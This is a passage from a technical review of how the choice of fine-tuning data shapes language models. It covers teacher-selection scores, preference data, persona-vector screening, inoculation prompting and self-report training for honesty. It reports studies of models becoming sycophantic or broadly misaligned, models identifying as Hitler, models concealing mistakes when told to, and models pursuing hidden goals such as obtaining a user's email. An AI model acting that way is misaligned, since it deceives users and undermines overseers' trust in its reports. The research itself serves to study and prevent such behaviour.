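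A higher score is better. The score ranked the three teachers correctly with a window of 5% to 25% of the preceding steps, but wider windows brought back the incorrect ranking.

The researchers then chose one correct solution for each of 817 problems and averaged the students' scores over seven mathematics tests:

| Choice of solution | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.7 | 65.1 |
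| Highest probability overall | 41.2 | 63.2 |
| Highest LALP | 44.0 | 72.6 |

The 32B student scored 71.9 when it trained on QwQ's solutions alone, so most of its gain could come from favouring the right teacher. Half of the 7B student's gain over selection by whole-solution probability came from a single test. LALP is also still biased towards long steps, because an improbable first token lowers a long step's average less.

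*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that the best teacher is the one whose early tokens have the lowest average loss under the student. This supports training on familiar text, at least when familiarity is measured early in a solution, where there has been little chance for repetition. Because the measure uses only early tokens, developers don't have to generate full solutions from every candidate teacher.

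### Improbable but highly ranked

Yang and colleagues look for text that is improbable under the student but consists of tokens the student ranks highly. Their rank-surprisal ratio (RSR) for a response is

$$\mathrm{RSR}(y) = \frac{\sum_t \min(\mathrm{rank}_t,\, 100)}{\sum_t -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and a lower value is better. The cap of 100 stops one bizarre token from dominating the sum.

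Three tokens from a solution by GPT-OSS-20B, scored under Qwen2.5-7B, show how the ratio behaves:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token ranked second | 0.067 | 2.70 | 2 | 0.74 |
| "product", after "cross" | 0.79 | 0.24 | 1 | 4.26 |
| "trick", after "no extra" | 0.00002 | 10.69 | 1,414, capped at 100 | 9.35 |

The token ranked second does best. The student gives it a probability of only 1 in 15, yet ranks just one other token higher. Training on "product", which ranks first, would teach the student little, and "trick" is too far from what the student would write. A text of only these three tokens would have a ratio of 103/13.63, or 7.56.

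Averaging the per-token ratios $r_t/s_t$ would be unstable, because a nearly certain token has a surprisal $s_t$ close to zero and so a very large ratio. Dividing the sum of $r_t$ by the sum of $s_t$ is equivalent to weighting each token's ratio by its surprisal, since $\sum s_t(r_t/s_t)/\sum s_t = \sum r_t/\sum s_t$.

A predictable token adds 1 to the numerator and almost nothing to the denominator, so RSR penalises the text that GRAPE selects. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, text that always uses the most likely token has a ratio of 2.80. The model's own samples average 1.75, and text from the more varied writer averages 1.52. Ranking the three by perplexity gives the reverse order.

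The idea came from the simulation described earlier, in which the student follows a dominant pattern 80% of the time and a rarer one the other 20%. The average token ratio was 1.69 for the dominant pattern, 1.30 for the rarer one and 2.23 for text unrelated to either. Yang and colleagues assumed that text following the rarer pattern was ideal for training, an assumption that only real training could test.

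### Fifty-five teacher-student pairs

For that test, 11 teachers with 4 to 671 billion parameters each solved the 5,000 problems three times. The researchers trained five base models on each teacher's solutions and averaged their scores on four mathematics tests. For each student, they then compared the order of the teachers under a given measure with the order of the resulting scores. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. These are averages over the five students, without the sign:

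| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 |
| Word-frequency score | 0.65 |
| Average rank | 0.59 |
| Average surprisal, local context | 0.51 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 |
| Teacher's own score | 0.23 |
| Teacher's size | 0.01 |

The word-frequency score is higher for longer text and for text with words such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore". It doesn't use the student model, yet it predicted results better than surprisal did.

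The ratio leads by a wide margin, but each correlation is based on 11 teachers. For a single student, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.96. Lowering the cap from 100 to 50 also cut the average correlation to 0.70. When Yang and colleagues computed the ratio under Qwen3-14B for all five students, the correlation was still 0.79. Much of what the ratio measures therefore seems to be how well text suits students in general, with a smaller part specific to each student.

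They also used the ratio to choose one of 33 solutions to every problem. The last two rows of this table are for comparison, and the last uses 11 solutions per problem:

| Solutions | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Longest | 71.4 | 27.3 | 45.4 | 51.3 | 27.1 |
| Best word-frequency score | 72.3 | 25.8 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 31.2 |
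| Best according to a judge model | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Lowest surprisal | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Smallest gradient | 72.7 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 59.1 | 30.9 |
| Lowest RSR | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
| Best single teacher | 77.4 | 28.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 34.2 |
| No selection, 55,000 solutions | 72.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 35.3 |

RSR beat every other method of choosing solutions to train on. Its margin over the best single teacher was about a point at most, and QwQ wrote 45% to 77% of the solutions RSR picked. But a developer would have to train on solutions from all 11 teachers to find out which teacher was best. Llama is an exception to the case for selection because it gained 13 points from having all the data.

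Restricting the choice to correct solutions where possible didn't help. The five students averaged 50.7 with that filter and 51.3 without it.

All the training data was mathematics, but the students also did better on GPQA's science questions, averaging 40.4 compared with 35.3 when trained on random solutions. The students were base models, so they had no assistant style to lose. Yang and colleagues say they have no theory of why the ratio works, and they didn't measure forgetting or any disposition.

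### Newer scores that disagree

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, start from how fast the loss falls. In very small training steps, a loss $L$ falls at the rate $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, so its relative rate of decline is $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2/L$. Computing full gradients for every candidate would be slow, so they use the gradient at the logits, which is the predicted distribution with one subtracted at the target. Let $E_k$ be the average squared length of that vector over the tokens of solution $k$, and $\ell_k$ the solution's average surprisal. After some rearranging, their score is proportional to

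$$2E_k - \frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}\,\ell_k$$

where the sums run over all candidate solutions to the problem. $E_k$ can't exceed 2, while surprisal has no upper limit. The score therefore rewards text that the student gets wrong, up to the point where the tokens become extremely unlikely.

They compared selection methods on a pool built the same way, with 33 solutions to each of 5,000 problems. A test problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right:

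| Solutions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.7 | 10.8 | 23.4 |
| Random | 48.4 | 21.0 | 32.8 |
| GRAPE | 46.4 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Local Naturalness | 49.5 | 22.8 | 33.5 |
| RSR | 50.9 | 22.5 | 32.4 |
| LARK | 58.0 | 26.3 | 41.1 |

GRAPE did worse than random selection for every student, and RSR did slightly worse than random for the smallest. The two papers' results also differ on which teachers are best. Yu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS and Phi-4 were among the best teachers for Qwen2.5-7B on a competition test, whereas Yang and colleagues found them the worst for the same student. Yu and colleagues counted the best of five attempts, which rewards variety, while Yang and colleagues averaged over attempts. This difference in scoring alone seems unlikely to explain a complete reversal, so the right teacher may also depend on the training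 settings.

Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, change both the candidates and the score. They average the weights of QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which answers briefly. Varying the proportions gives a series of teachers in between. For each token they compute $U_t$, the total probability the student gives to all the tokens it ranks higher. Their learnable surprisal score is the share of a solution's surprisal that remains after a penalty for high $U_t$:

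$$\frac{\sum_t S_t\,(1-U_t)^4}{\sum_t S_t}$$

where $S_t$ is the token's surprisal and a higher score is better. This addresses a weakness of rank, which counts the preferred tokens but ignores how strongly the student prefers them. Consider again a token with a probability of 0.05, either behind one rival at 0.94 or behind 14 rivals at 0.06 each:

| | One strong rival | Fourteen weak rivals |
|---|---|---|
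| Rank-surprisal ratio (lower is better) | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| Squared error in LARK (higher is better) | 1.79 | 0.95 |
| $(1-U_t)^4$ in MI-Distillation (higher is better) | 0.00001 | 0.0007 |

RSR and LARK rate the token higher when the student gives most of its probability to one other token. The learnable surprisal score rates it higher when that probability is spread over many tokens, though it gives a low value in both cases. The first case is the "confident conflict" that Diao and colleagues linked to forgetting. Text that scores well under RSR or LARK could therefore teach mathematics quickly and do more damage to the student's other abilities, but neither paper tested for that.

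With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the student, each method chose training text from the same pool of correct solutions. Choosing the highest learnable surprisal scores gave an average of 47.1 on five tests, compared with 44.9 for the lowest perplexity, 44.0 for random choice and 42.1 for the lowest learnable surprisal scores. Nearly two thirds of the advantage over perplexity came from one test. Lan and colleagues' main experiments don't include RSR, so they don't show whether replacing rank with probability is an improvement.

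### A short trial run

All these scores describe the text before any training. TuneAhead, the prediction system from Luo and colleagues, combines perplexity and other properties of the data with measurements from the first 100 training steps. They tested it on 370 LoRA runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it hadn't learned from. The error column gives the typical (root-mean-square) miss in predicting the final MMLU score:

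| Basis of the prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 6.58 |
| Data features, including perplexity | 3.50 |
| Speed of the early fall in loss | 3.33 |
| All 24 features | 1.47 |

Perplexity was of some use, since its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the results. But the runs varied enormously, and fewer than half ended above 50%, so much of the task was to spot failures. The most influential features were how stable the loss was and how little it changed when the researchers slightly disturbed the weights, followed by outliers and near-duplicates in the data. On Llama 3 8B, with fewer past runs to learn from, the full system's predictions were off by 5.02 points, and those from perplexity alone were off by 10.01.

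### Preference pairs and the model's own responses

Preference training has the same trade-off. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example contains two responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The responses can come from a fixed dataset, or the developer can sample them from the model and use a separate preference model to label the preferred one.

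*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice ...* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources over two rounds of training, using the same preference model to label both. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's win rate against reference replies. Before the second round shown here, every model had trained on static pairs.

| Model (win rate before training) | Round 1: static | Round 1: own | Round 2: static | Round 2: own |
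|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (24.6%) | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr 7B (8.1%) | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 (5.8%) | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

In the first round, Llama's own responses were three times as effective as the static pairs, while Zephyr's were 0.4 times as effective. After a round of training on the static pairs, Zephyr's own responses were also more effective than the static pairs.

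Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In "preference injection", the model hasn't yet learned what good responses look like and rarely produces one, so it needs varied examples from elsewhere. In "preference fine-tuning", it can already produce good responses and gains more from high-quality pairs, which its own samples can now supply.

To separate variety from quality, one experiment trained Zephyr on pairs that Llama had written, which were better than the static pairs but less varied. These pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points in the first round, less than half the gain from static pairs. The gain was 8.6 points in the second round, nearly three times that from static pairs. Neither source was on-policy for Zephyr, so the reversal can't be due to on-policy sampling. This comparison used only one model.

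To test which stage a model is in, a preference model compares the model's own responses with the static ones, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. This doesn't measure distance. Before training, Llama's own responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. (The paper's formula for this score gives the static responses' share instead, but only this reading fits its algorithm.) The test failed once on these three models. After a first round of training on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons, so the test favored its own responses again, but training on them raised its win rate by 5.5 points, while training on static pairs raised it by 8.5.

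Zephyr may have learned from the static pairs, among other things, to write longer replies. Its replies more than doubled in length after the first round of training on those pairs, but grew by only about half after training on its own samples. The benchmark corrects for length, but fuller answers can also be better, and a model that rarely writes them will have few among its own samples.

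## Predicting which traits a text will teach

Two other replies to the invoice complaint are "Aye, I botched the sum, 'tis 421" and "It's 412, so check your own sums." If they have the same length and the same average surprisal, training starts from the same loss on each, but the first teaches the model an odd way of talking and the second teaches it to blame the user. To predict which traits a dataset will teach, a developer needs to measure the direction in which its text differs from the model's own output, as well as how far it differs.

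### Distance along one direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed such a measure, projection difference, in the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. It uses a model's activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that represent each token at each layer of the network. To screen a dataset for one trait, a developer would:

1. Collect some responses that show the trait and some that don't.
2. Average the activations at one layer over each group and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract it from nothing more than a description of the trait.
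3. Rescale the vector to a length of 1.
4. Run the starting model over a training prompt and its target, average the activations over the target's tokens, and take the dot product with the persona vector. This is the target's projection.
5. Have the starting model answer the same prompt, and compute the projection of its answer in the same way.
6. Subtract the answer's projection from the target's, and average the differences over the dataset.

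In symbols,

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v^\top\left[a(x_i,y_i) - a(x_i,y_i')\right]$$

where $v$ is the persona vector, $a$ the average activation over a response, $y_i$ the target and $y_i'$ the model's own answer.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the persona vector for blaming the user were (0.6, 0.8). The "Aye" reply differs from the model's own answer by (1.6, −1.2), and the blaming reply differs from it by (1.2, 1.6). Both differences have length 2, but the first has a projection of 0 onto the persona vector and the second has a projection of 2.

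The model's own answer is the baseline, as entropy was for surprisal. If the targets are unfiltered samples from the starting model, the average difference is zero for every trait. Without the baseline, a flattering target would score high even if the model already flattered users just as much and training on it would change little.

### What the shortcut leaves out

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive projection difference from influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They take the behaviour to be the projection of the model's activation on $v$ for some test prompt. They also replace the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is very expensive to compute, with the identity matrix. Apart from its sign, the influence of a training example then becomes

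$$v^\top M\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}$$

where $\nabla_a \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The matrix $M$ describes how a change at the training example carries over to the test prompt, much like $\mathcal{K}$ in Ren and Sutherland's formula. Kowal and colleagues replace $M$ with the identity matrix too, and approximate the gradient by the difference between the activations for the target and for the model's own answer.

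The last replacement for $M$ assumes that every change carries over fully to every prompt. Projection difference therefore estimates the direction in which an example changes the model, but not how much that change will carry over to other prompts.

To test the measure, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave much more widely. One dataset contained bad medical advice and another mistakes in grade-school mathematics. Half of the examples in each of the four datasets were harmless. A judge model scored the tuned models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

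The researchers ranked the examples with several methods, removed those at the top or bottom of each ranking, and trained again. Removing the top examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset did.

On medical advice and on a dataset of misaligned opinions, projection difference was better than influence functions at finding the examples that made the model "evil". It was less reliable on the mathematics mistakes, where projection without the baseline sometimes failed completely. This fits the derivation, because a wrong sum has little in common with the test questions, which included one about how to get revenge.

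For 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the matrix of second derivatives. Projection difference took 142 seconds, most of it spent generating the model's own answers, and projection without the baseline took 57 seconds.

Another test of the methods used OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Using only the 5% of examples that projection without the baseline ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Projection difference gave comparable results. These results support the methods only modestly, since the whole effect is less than two points out of 100 and smaller training sets did less harm anyway.

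All of these tests rank examples within a dataset. They don't show that a dataset's average projection difference predicts the size of the shift.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar score to ordinary instruction data with no harmful content. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model comply with more harmful requests, even though it can still tell them apart from harmless ones. The researchers computed a compliance direction from replies that fulfilled harmful requests and replies that refused them. Training on the examples that shifted activations furthest along this direction reduced safety the most. These examples tended to be long answers to open-ended questions.

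*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a screen that compares two sets of training texts on eight traits at once. Both sets were designed to teach a model the same seven false facts, but in different ways. Sycophancy was the only trait that differed between the sets for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Such a screen can't flag a trait that nobody thought to include.

### When no single example stands out

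Filtering by activations failed when the trait was spread thinly over the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines how often OLMo-3-7B gives up a correct answer when a user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training on about 260,000 pairs of responses. Only 11 of the conversations had a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in wrongly in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an activation probe barely reduced the sycophancy, although the same method had worked for other behaviours.

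The sycophancy of the models that wrote the responses predicted the trained models' sycophancy better than the text did. The researchers trained 15 versions on preferred and rejected responses from different pairs of models. The log of the ratio of the pair's sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training on responses from the original pair produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%.

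This happened in preference training, and SFT on the preferred responses alone caused less than half of the increase. But if every example pushes slightly in the same direction, any filter that looks for extreme examples could miss the push, though an average over the whole dataset might detect it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) proposes such a measure for preference data, the average difference in projection between preferred and rejected responses.

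The effect of a text also depends on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA moved its activations along a misalignment direction, but training all the weights on the same data did not. Projection difference depends only on the data and the starting model, so it would be the same for both runs.

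Instead of projecting the data onto a chosen direction, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, add the data's average activation to the starting model while it answers test questions. This simulates training without changing any weights. They tried it on texts that seemed unrelated to pandas, Ronald Reagan and the other subjects below but changed a model's preferences anyway. The figures are the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named each as its favourite animal, leader or place:

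| Subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method got the direction right for three subjects and badly underestimated the effect for Reagan. It predicted a rise for New York City, but the preference almost disappeared. The researchers tried several strengths for the added activation and reported the best result, so even the close matches are not true forecasts.

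The most broadly tested method doesn't use activations. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and checked whether each of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy, became more common. Their forecasting method has a language model read samples of the data and rate how coherently they push towards a given failure and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A small statistical model combines these ratings with how often that failure usually appears and how prone the starting model already is to it.

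On new datasets and stronger models, the statistical model's forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. When leading language models were asked for forecasts directly, the best reached 0.653. The statistical model relied almost entirely on how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. How often the starting model already showed the failure was not a useful predictor by itself, with an AUROC of 0.410.

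The researchers measured outcomes with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match its behavior in conversation. Filtering real chat data with the forecasts usually helped the tuned models do better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

### Surprising words that spread

The probability of a single word can predict how far a new fact will leak into unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* using Outlandish, a dataset they built of 1,320 short texts that range from plain facts to scrambled words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician", with 110 texts per keyword.

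The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, mixed into ordinary training data. They then tested it on sentence openings on the same theme but unrelated to the text. One text said that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model wrote that polluted water could be vermilion. Their priming score is the average increase in the probability of the keyword $k$ over the test openings $c_j$:

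$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(k \mid c_j)}{p_{\text{before}}(k \mid c_j)}\right]$$

Of eight measures taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it, the probability of the keyword in its context predicted priming most consistently. The keyword tended to spread when that probability was below about 0.001, a surprisal of 6.9 nats, and spread little when it was higher. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because texts with the same keyword were tested with the same openings.

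The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models from 2023 and 2024. It appeared after a model had trained on a text only three times, with 19 batches of other data between repetitions. It was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

The size of the gradient can't explain the threshold, because a keyword with a probability of 0.1 already produces 90% of the largest possible gradient. An unlikely keyword does need more updates before the model learns it. But if that explained the threshold, a keyword should spread more as the model memorises its text, and Sun and colleagues found this in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama. They have no explanation for the effect.

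They found two ways to reduce priming. One, the "stepping-stone" method, rewrites a text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the keyword. Applied to the 48 texts that had spread most, it reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the model still learned the original text. This result also suggests that the keyword's low probability helps cause the spread.

Rewriting can divide the surprisal of a new fact among several tokens, but it can't remove the minimum distance for that fact. In the earlier example, "Tampere" had a surprisal of 9.2 nats, well past the threshold. If that were split evenly over three tokens, each would have a probability of about 0.05.

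The other remedy discards the largest 8% of the parameter updates. In PaLM 2 this reduced priming by a median of 96%, with little effect on memorisation. Ye and colleagues similarly recovered lost facts by resetting the parameters that had changed most.

Keyword probability is harder to apply to a disposition, which seldom depends on one word. For example, the developer could measure the probability of "wrong" in "I was wrong", but a model can admit a mistake in many other ways.

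### A prompt that makes the trait expected

A developer can also make an unwanted trait less surprising to the model without changing the target text, by asking for the trait in the training prompt and removing the request after training. This technique, called inoculation prompting, also reduced the damage from a teacher's style.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The tuned model then answered ordinary chat prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In another run, they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." to the Spanish examples only. When tested without that prompt, the model never answered in Spanish.

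One suggested explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The gradient formula implies that this could work only if the instruction makes the trait likely, not just slightly less surprising. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish opening from 0.001 to 0.9, the size of the gradient on its logit falls from 0.999 to 0.1. If it raises the probability only to 0.01, the size is still 0.99.

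The language experiment has a simpler explanation, though. All the training examples without a system prompt were in French, so the model could have learned to answer in French whenever there was no system prompt. Any distinctive label on the Spanish examples might have worked as well.

Another experiment is harder to explain that way. Every training example included an instruction to use Spanish, and every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the instruction, the tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. If the instruction were only a label, it would have affected both habits equally. GPT-4.1 did use capitals less often than after ordinary training, but Tan and colleagues did not find this reduction when they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B.

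The meaning of the prompt matters in other cases too. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code prevented emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, while a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught Qwen that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob." worked about as well as the direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice." had a weaker effect than the instruction to use capitals.

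*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an earlier finding that prompts work better the more strongly they bring out the trait before training. The reverse also seems to hold. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment that pushed a model's activations away from a misaligned persona during training, which should have made the harmful targets more surprising to the model. Misalignment after training rose from about 24% to 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered misalignment. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and one random seed per condition.

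Reduced surprise can't be the whole explanation, because inoculated models often learn the trait and show it only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models whose fine-tuning data led them to identify as Hitler. The inoculation prompt was an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. The inoculated models identified as Hitler 90% of the time with this prompt and never without it. An untrained model would presumably choose Hitler only rarely under such a vague prompt, so the prompt can't have made those answers likely, and the models had instead learned the identity and tied it to the prompt.

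Other prompts can bring a trait back too. Without a system prompt, the same inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. Under some other prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to as much as 13%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that after one standard form of inoculation, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned if the user typed the name of the trait. Inoculating with a specially trained token instead of the name kept this to 8% or less. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that in two sizes of Qwen2.5, prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they produced activations closer to those under the training prompt. Similarity of activations predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning.

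Both mechanisms probably contribute. If a prompt already brings out the trait, training has little left to change, and whatever the model does learn tends to depend on that prompt.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation with other ways to suppress an unwanted trait during preference training. They rewrote 5% of the data to teach Llama 3.1 8B traits such as overconfidence or formality. Three methods suppressed the traits fairly consistently: inoculation, adding the trait's activation direction during training, and subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. Deleting the tokens most associated with a trait worked less well when the trait was spread over the whole reply.

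### From uptake to spread

How often a model shows a trait in situations like the training examples is its uptake. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that uptake predicts how often the trait appears elsewhere. They fine-tuned five chat models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medical advice, and measured the same behaviour in other fields, such as cooking or finance. After a transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line:

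$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $\alpha$ were −0.6 and $\beta$ were 0.6 (invented values), an uptake of 50% would correspond to a rate of 27% in the other field, and an uptake of 90% to a rate of 57%.

The line explained at least 90% of the variation in each of 14 pairs of fields. For a model left out of the fit, it explained a median of 94% for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line, so those settings reduced spread by reducing uptake. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice, which then spread less at the same uptake. It made little difference for sycophancy, which was about as common in the other fields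 as in the trained one.

The best-supported ways to predict, before training, whether a model will pick up a trait are specific to that trait. Projection difference can rank the examples in a dataset if the trait is known and the tests resemble the training data. For comparing whole datasets, the best-supported predictor is a language model's rating of how broadly each one encourages misbehaviour. Keyword probability predicts how far a single fact will spread, and has done so more consistently than overall loss.

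All these measurements come from soon after training, so high uptake doesn't guarantee that a disposition will last.

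## Whether familiar training text makes a disposition hold

A disposition can hold in new situations, under pressure from the prompt, and through further training. Researchers have tested all three, but they rarely varied how far the training text lay from the model's own output, and when they did, something else usually changed too.

The question is hard to answer partly because the distance between the situations in training and those in the test also matters. A developer could train a model to admit arithmetic mistakes, using examples in the model's own words, then test whether it reports deleting the wrong file. The training text would be familiar to the model, but the test situation would be far from those in training. If the model instead learned from text written by someone else and was tested on more arithmetic, only the training text would be unfamiliar.

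How far a disposition spreads depends on what the model learned earlier as well as on the fine-tuning text. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses. In one copy's documents, the cheeses were good because they were affordable, and in the other's because they were American. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards the first copy preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

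### Confessing to wrong answers

In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared familiar and unfamiliar training text for one disposition, honesty about false answers. They used self-report fine-tuning. In each training conversation, the assistant answers a factual question, the user asks whether it lied, and the assistant answers truthfully. Half of the first answers are wrong. Earlier work had found that models trained this way also disclosed hidden objectives in quite different tasks.

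Because the wrong answers are training targets too, the method also teaches the model to give more of them. Chaurasia and colleagues hoped to avoid this by using mistakes that the model already makes. They asked GPT-4.1 each multiple-choice question ten times at a high temperature and kept the questions it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. One training set used wrong answers from these samples, and the other used wrong options that the model had never chosen. Each set had 1,188 conversations about the same 594 questions, with the same wording around the answers. A second pair of sets, with 976 conversations each, used free-form answers.

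The first test put the tuned models under pressure. The researchers wrote an answer into the model's turn, correct half of the time, and then asked the model whether it had been truthful. The score is the rate of confession after wrong answers minus the rate after correct ones. Without a system prompt, every model confessed reliably, including the untrained one. When a system prompt told the models to defend their answer, only the untrained model stopped confessing. The two kinds of training came apart when the prompt also told the models to conceal the mistake:

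| | Foreign errors | Own errors | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession score under pressure to conceal | 48 | 5 | about 5 |
| Wrong answers to new factual questions | 48% | 11% | 9% |

The first row comes from 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to 10 points. That is too small to explain the gap, but another training run might give a different gap.

The gap was wider in a test that was less similar to the training. The model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, either to get the user's email address or to steer the user to a particular link. The version trained on foreign errors almost always admitted the goal when asked directly, and it was the only version that reliably disclosed the goal in response to open-ended questions.

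The second row of the table shows the drawback. It gives the error rate on questions that untrained GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, for the models trained on free-form answers. The study's introduction reports an untrained error rate of essentially zero. The original version of the method, which also uses foreign errors, gave 43%. The gradient calculation would predict the low figure for own errors, because training the model to be wrong half of the time changes little on questions it already gets wrong 20% to 60% of the time.

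Familiar text protected the model's knowledge, but unfamiliar text made its honesty more robust. The confession had the same wording in both sets, though, and the sets differed in how familiar the wrong answer before it was to the model. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a confession holds better when the model phrases it in its own way.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in honesty. The first was that the model believes its own mistakes, so it doesn't experience the training as admitting an error. They built two further sets of own errors, matched for the difficulty of the questions. In one, the model had given the wrong answer in 13% of samples on average, and in the other in 65%. Both versions did about equally well at disclosing the secret goal, and both did much worse than the version trained on foreign errors. (A question that the model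 gets right at least 40% of the time can't have a wrong answer with a share of 65%, so this test must have used other questions or another definition of the share.)

This counts against belief as the explanation, but it covers a narrow range of distances. Shares of 13% and 65% correspond to surprisals of 2.0 and 0.4 nats. A foreign answer might have a surprisal of 5 nats or 10, and ten samples aren't enough to distinguish the two. They also can't show that the answer is rare, because an answer with 10% probability is missing from ten samples 35% of the time. In the earlier experiments on priming, a new keyword spread mainly when its probability was below about 0.001. A similar threshold could exist here without affecting results between 13% and 65%.

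The results don't fit the other explanation, that the model trained on its own errors had learned only to reject its own answers. Such a model should have accepted wrong answers from other sources, but both models rejected those 89% of the time. The model trained on its own errors did reject its own wrong answers more often than the other model did (47% compared with 27%), but this didn't help it elsewhere.

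The researchers now suspect that the training transfers a habit of reporting in line with one's beliefs. A model reports accurately when it disowns an answer it would never give, but it partly contradicts itself when it disowns one it often gives. If this hypothesis is right, weakly held errors should have transferred better than strongly held ones, but they didn't.

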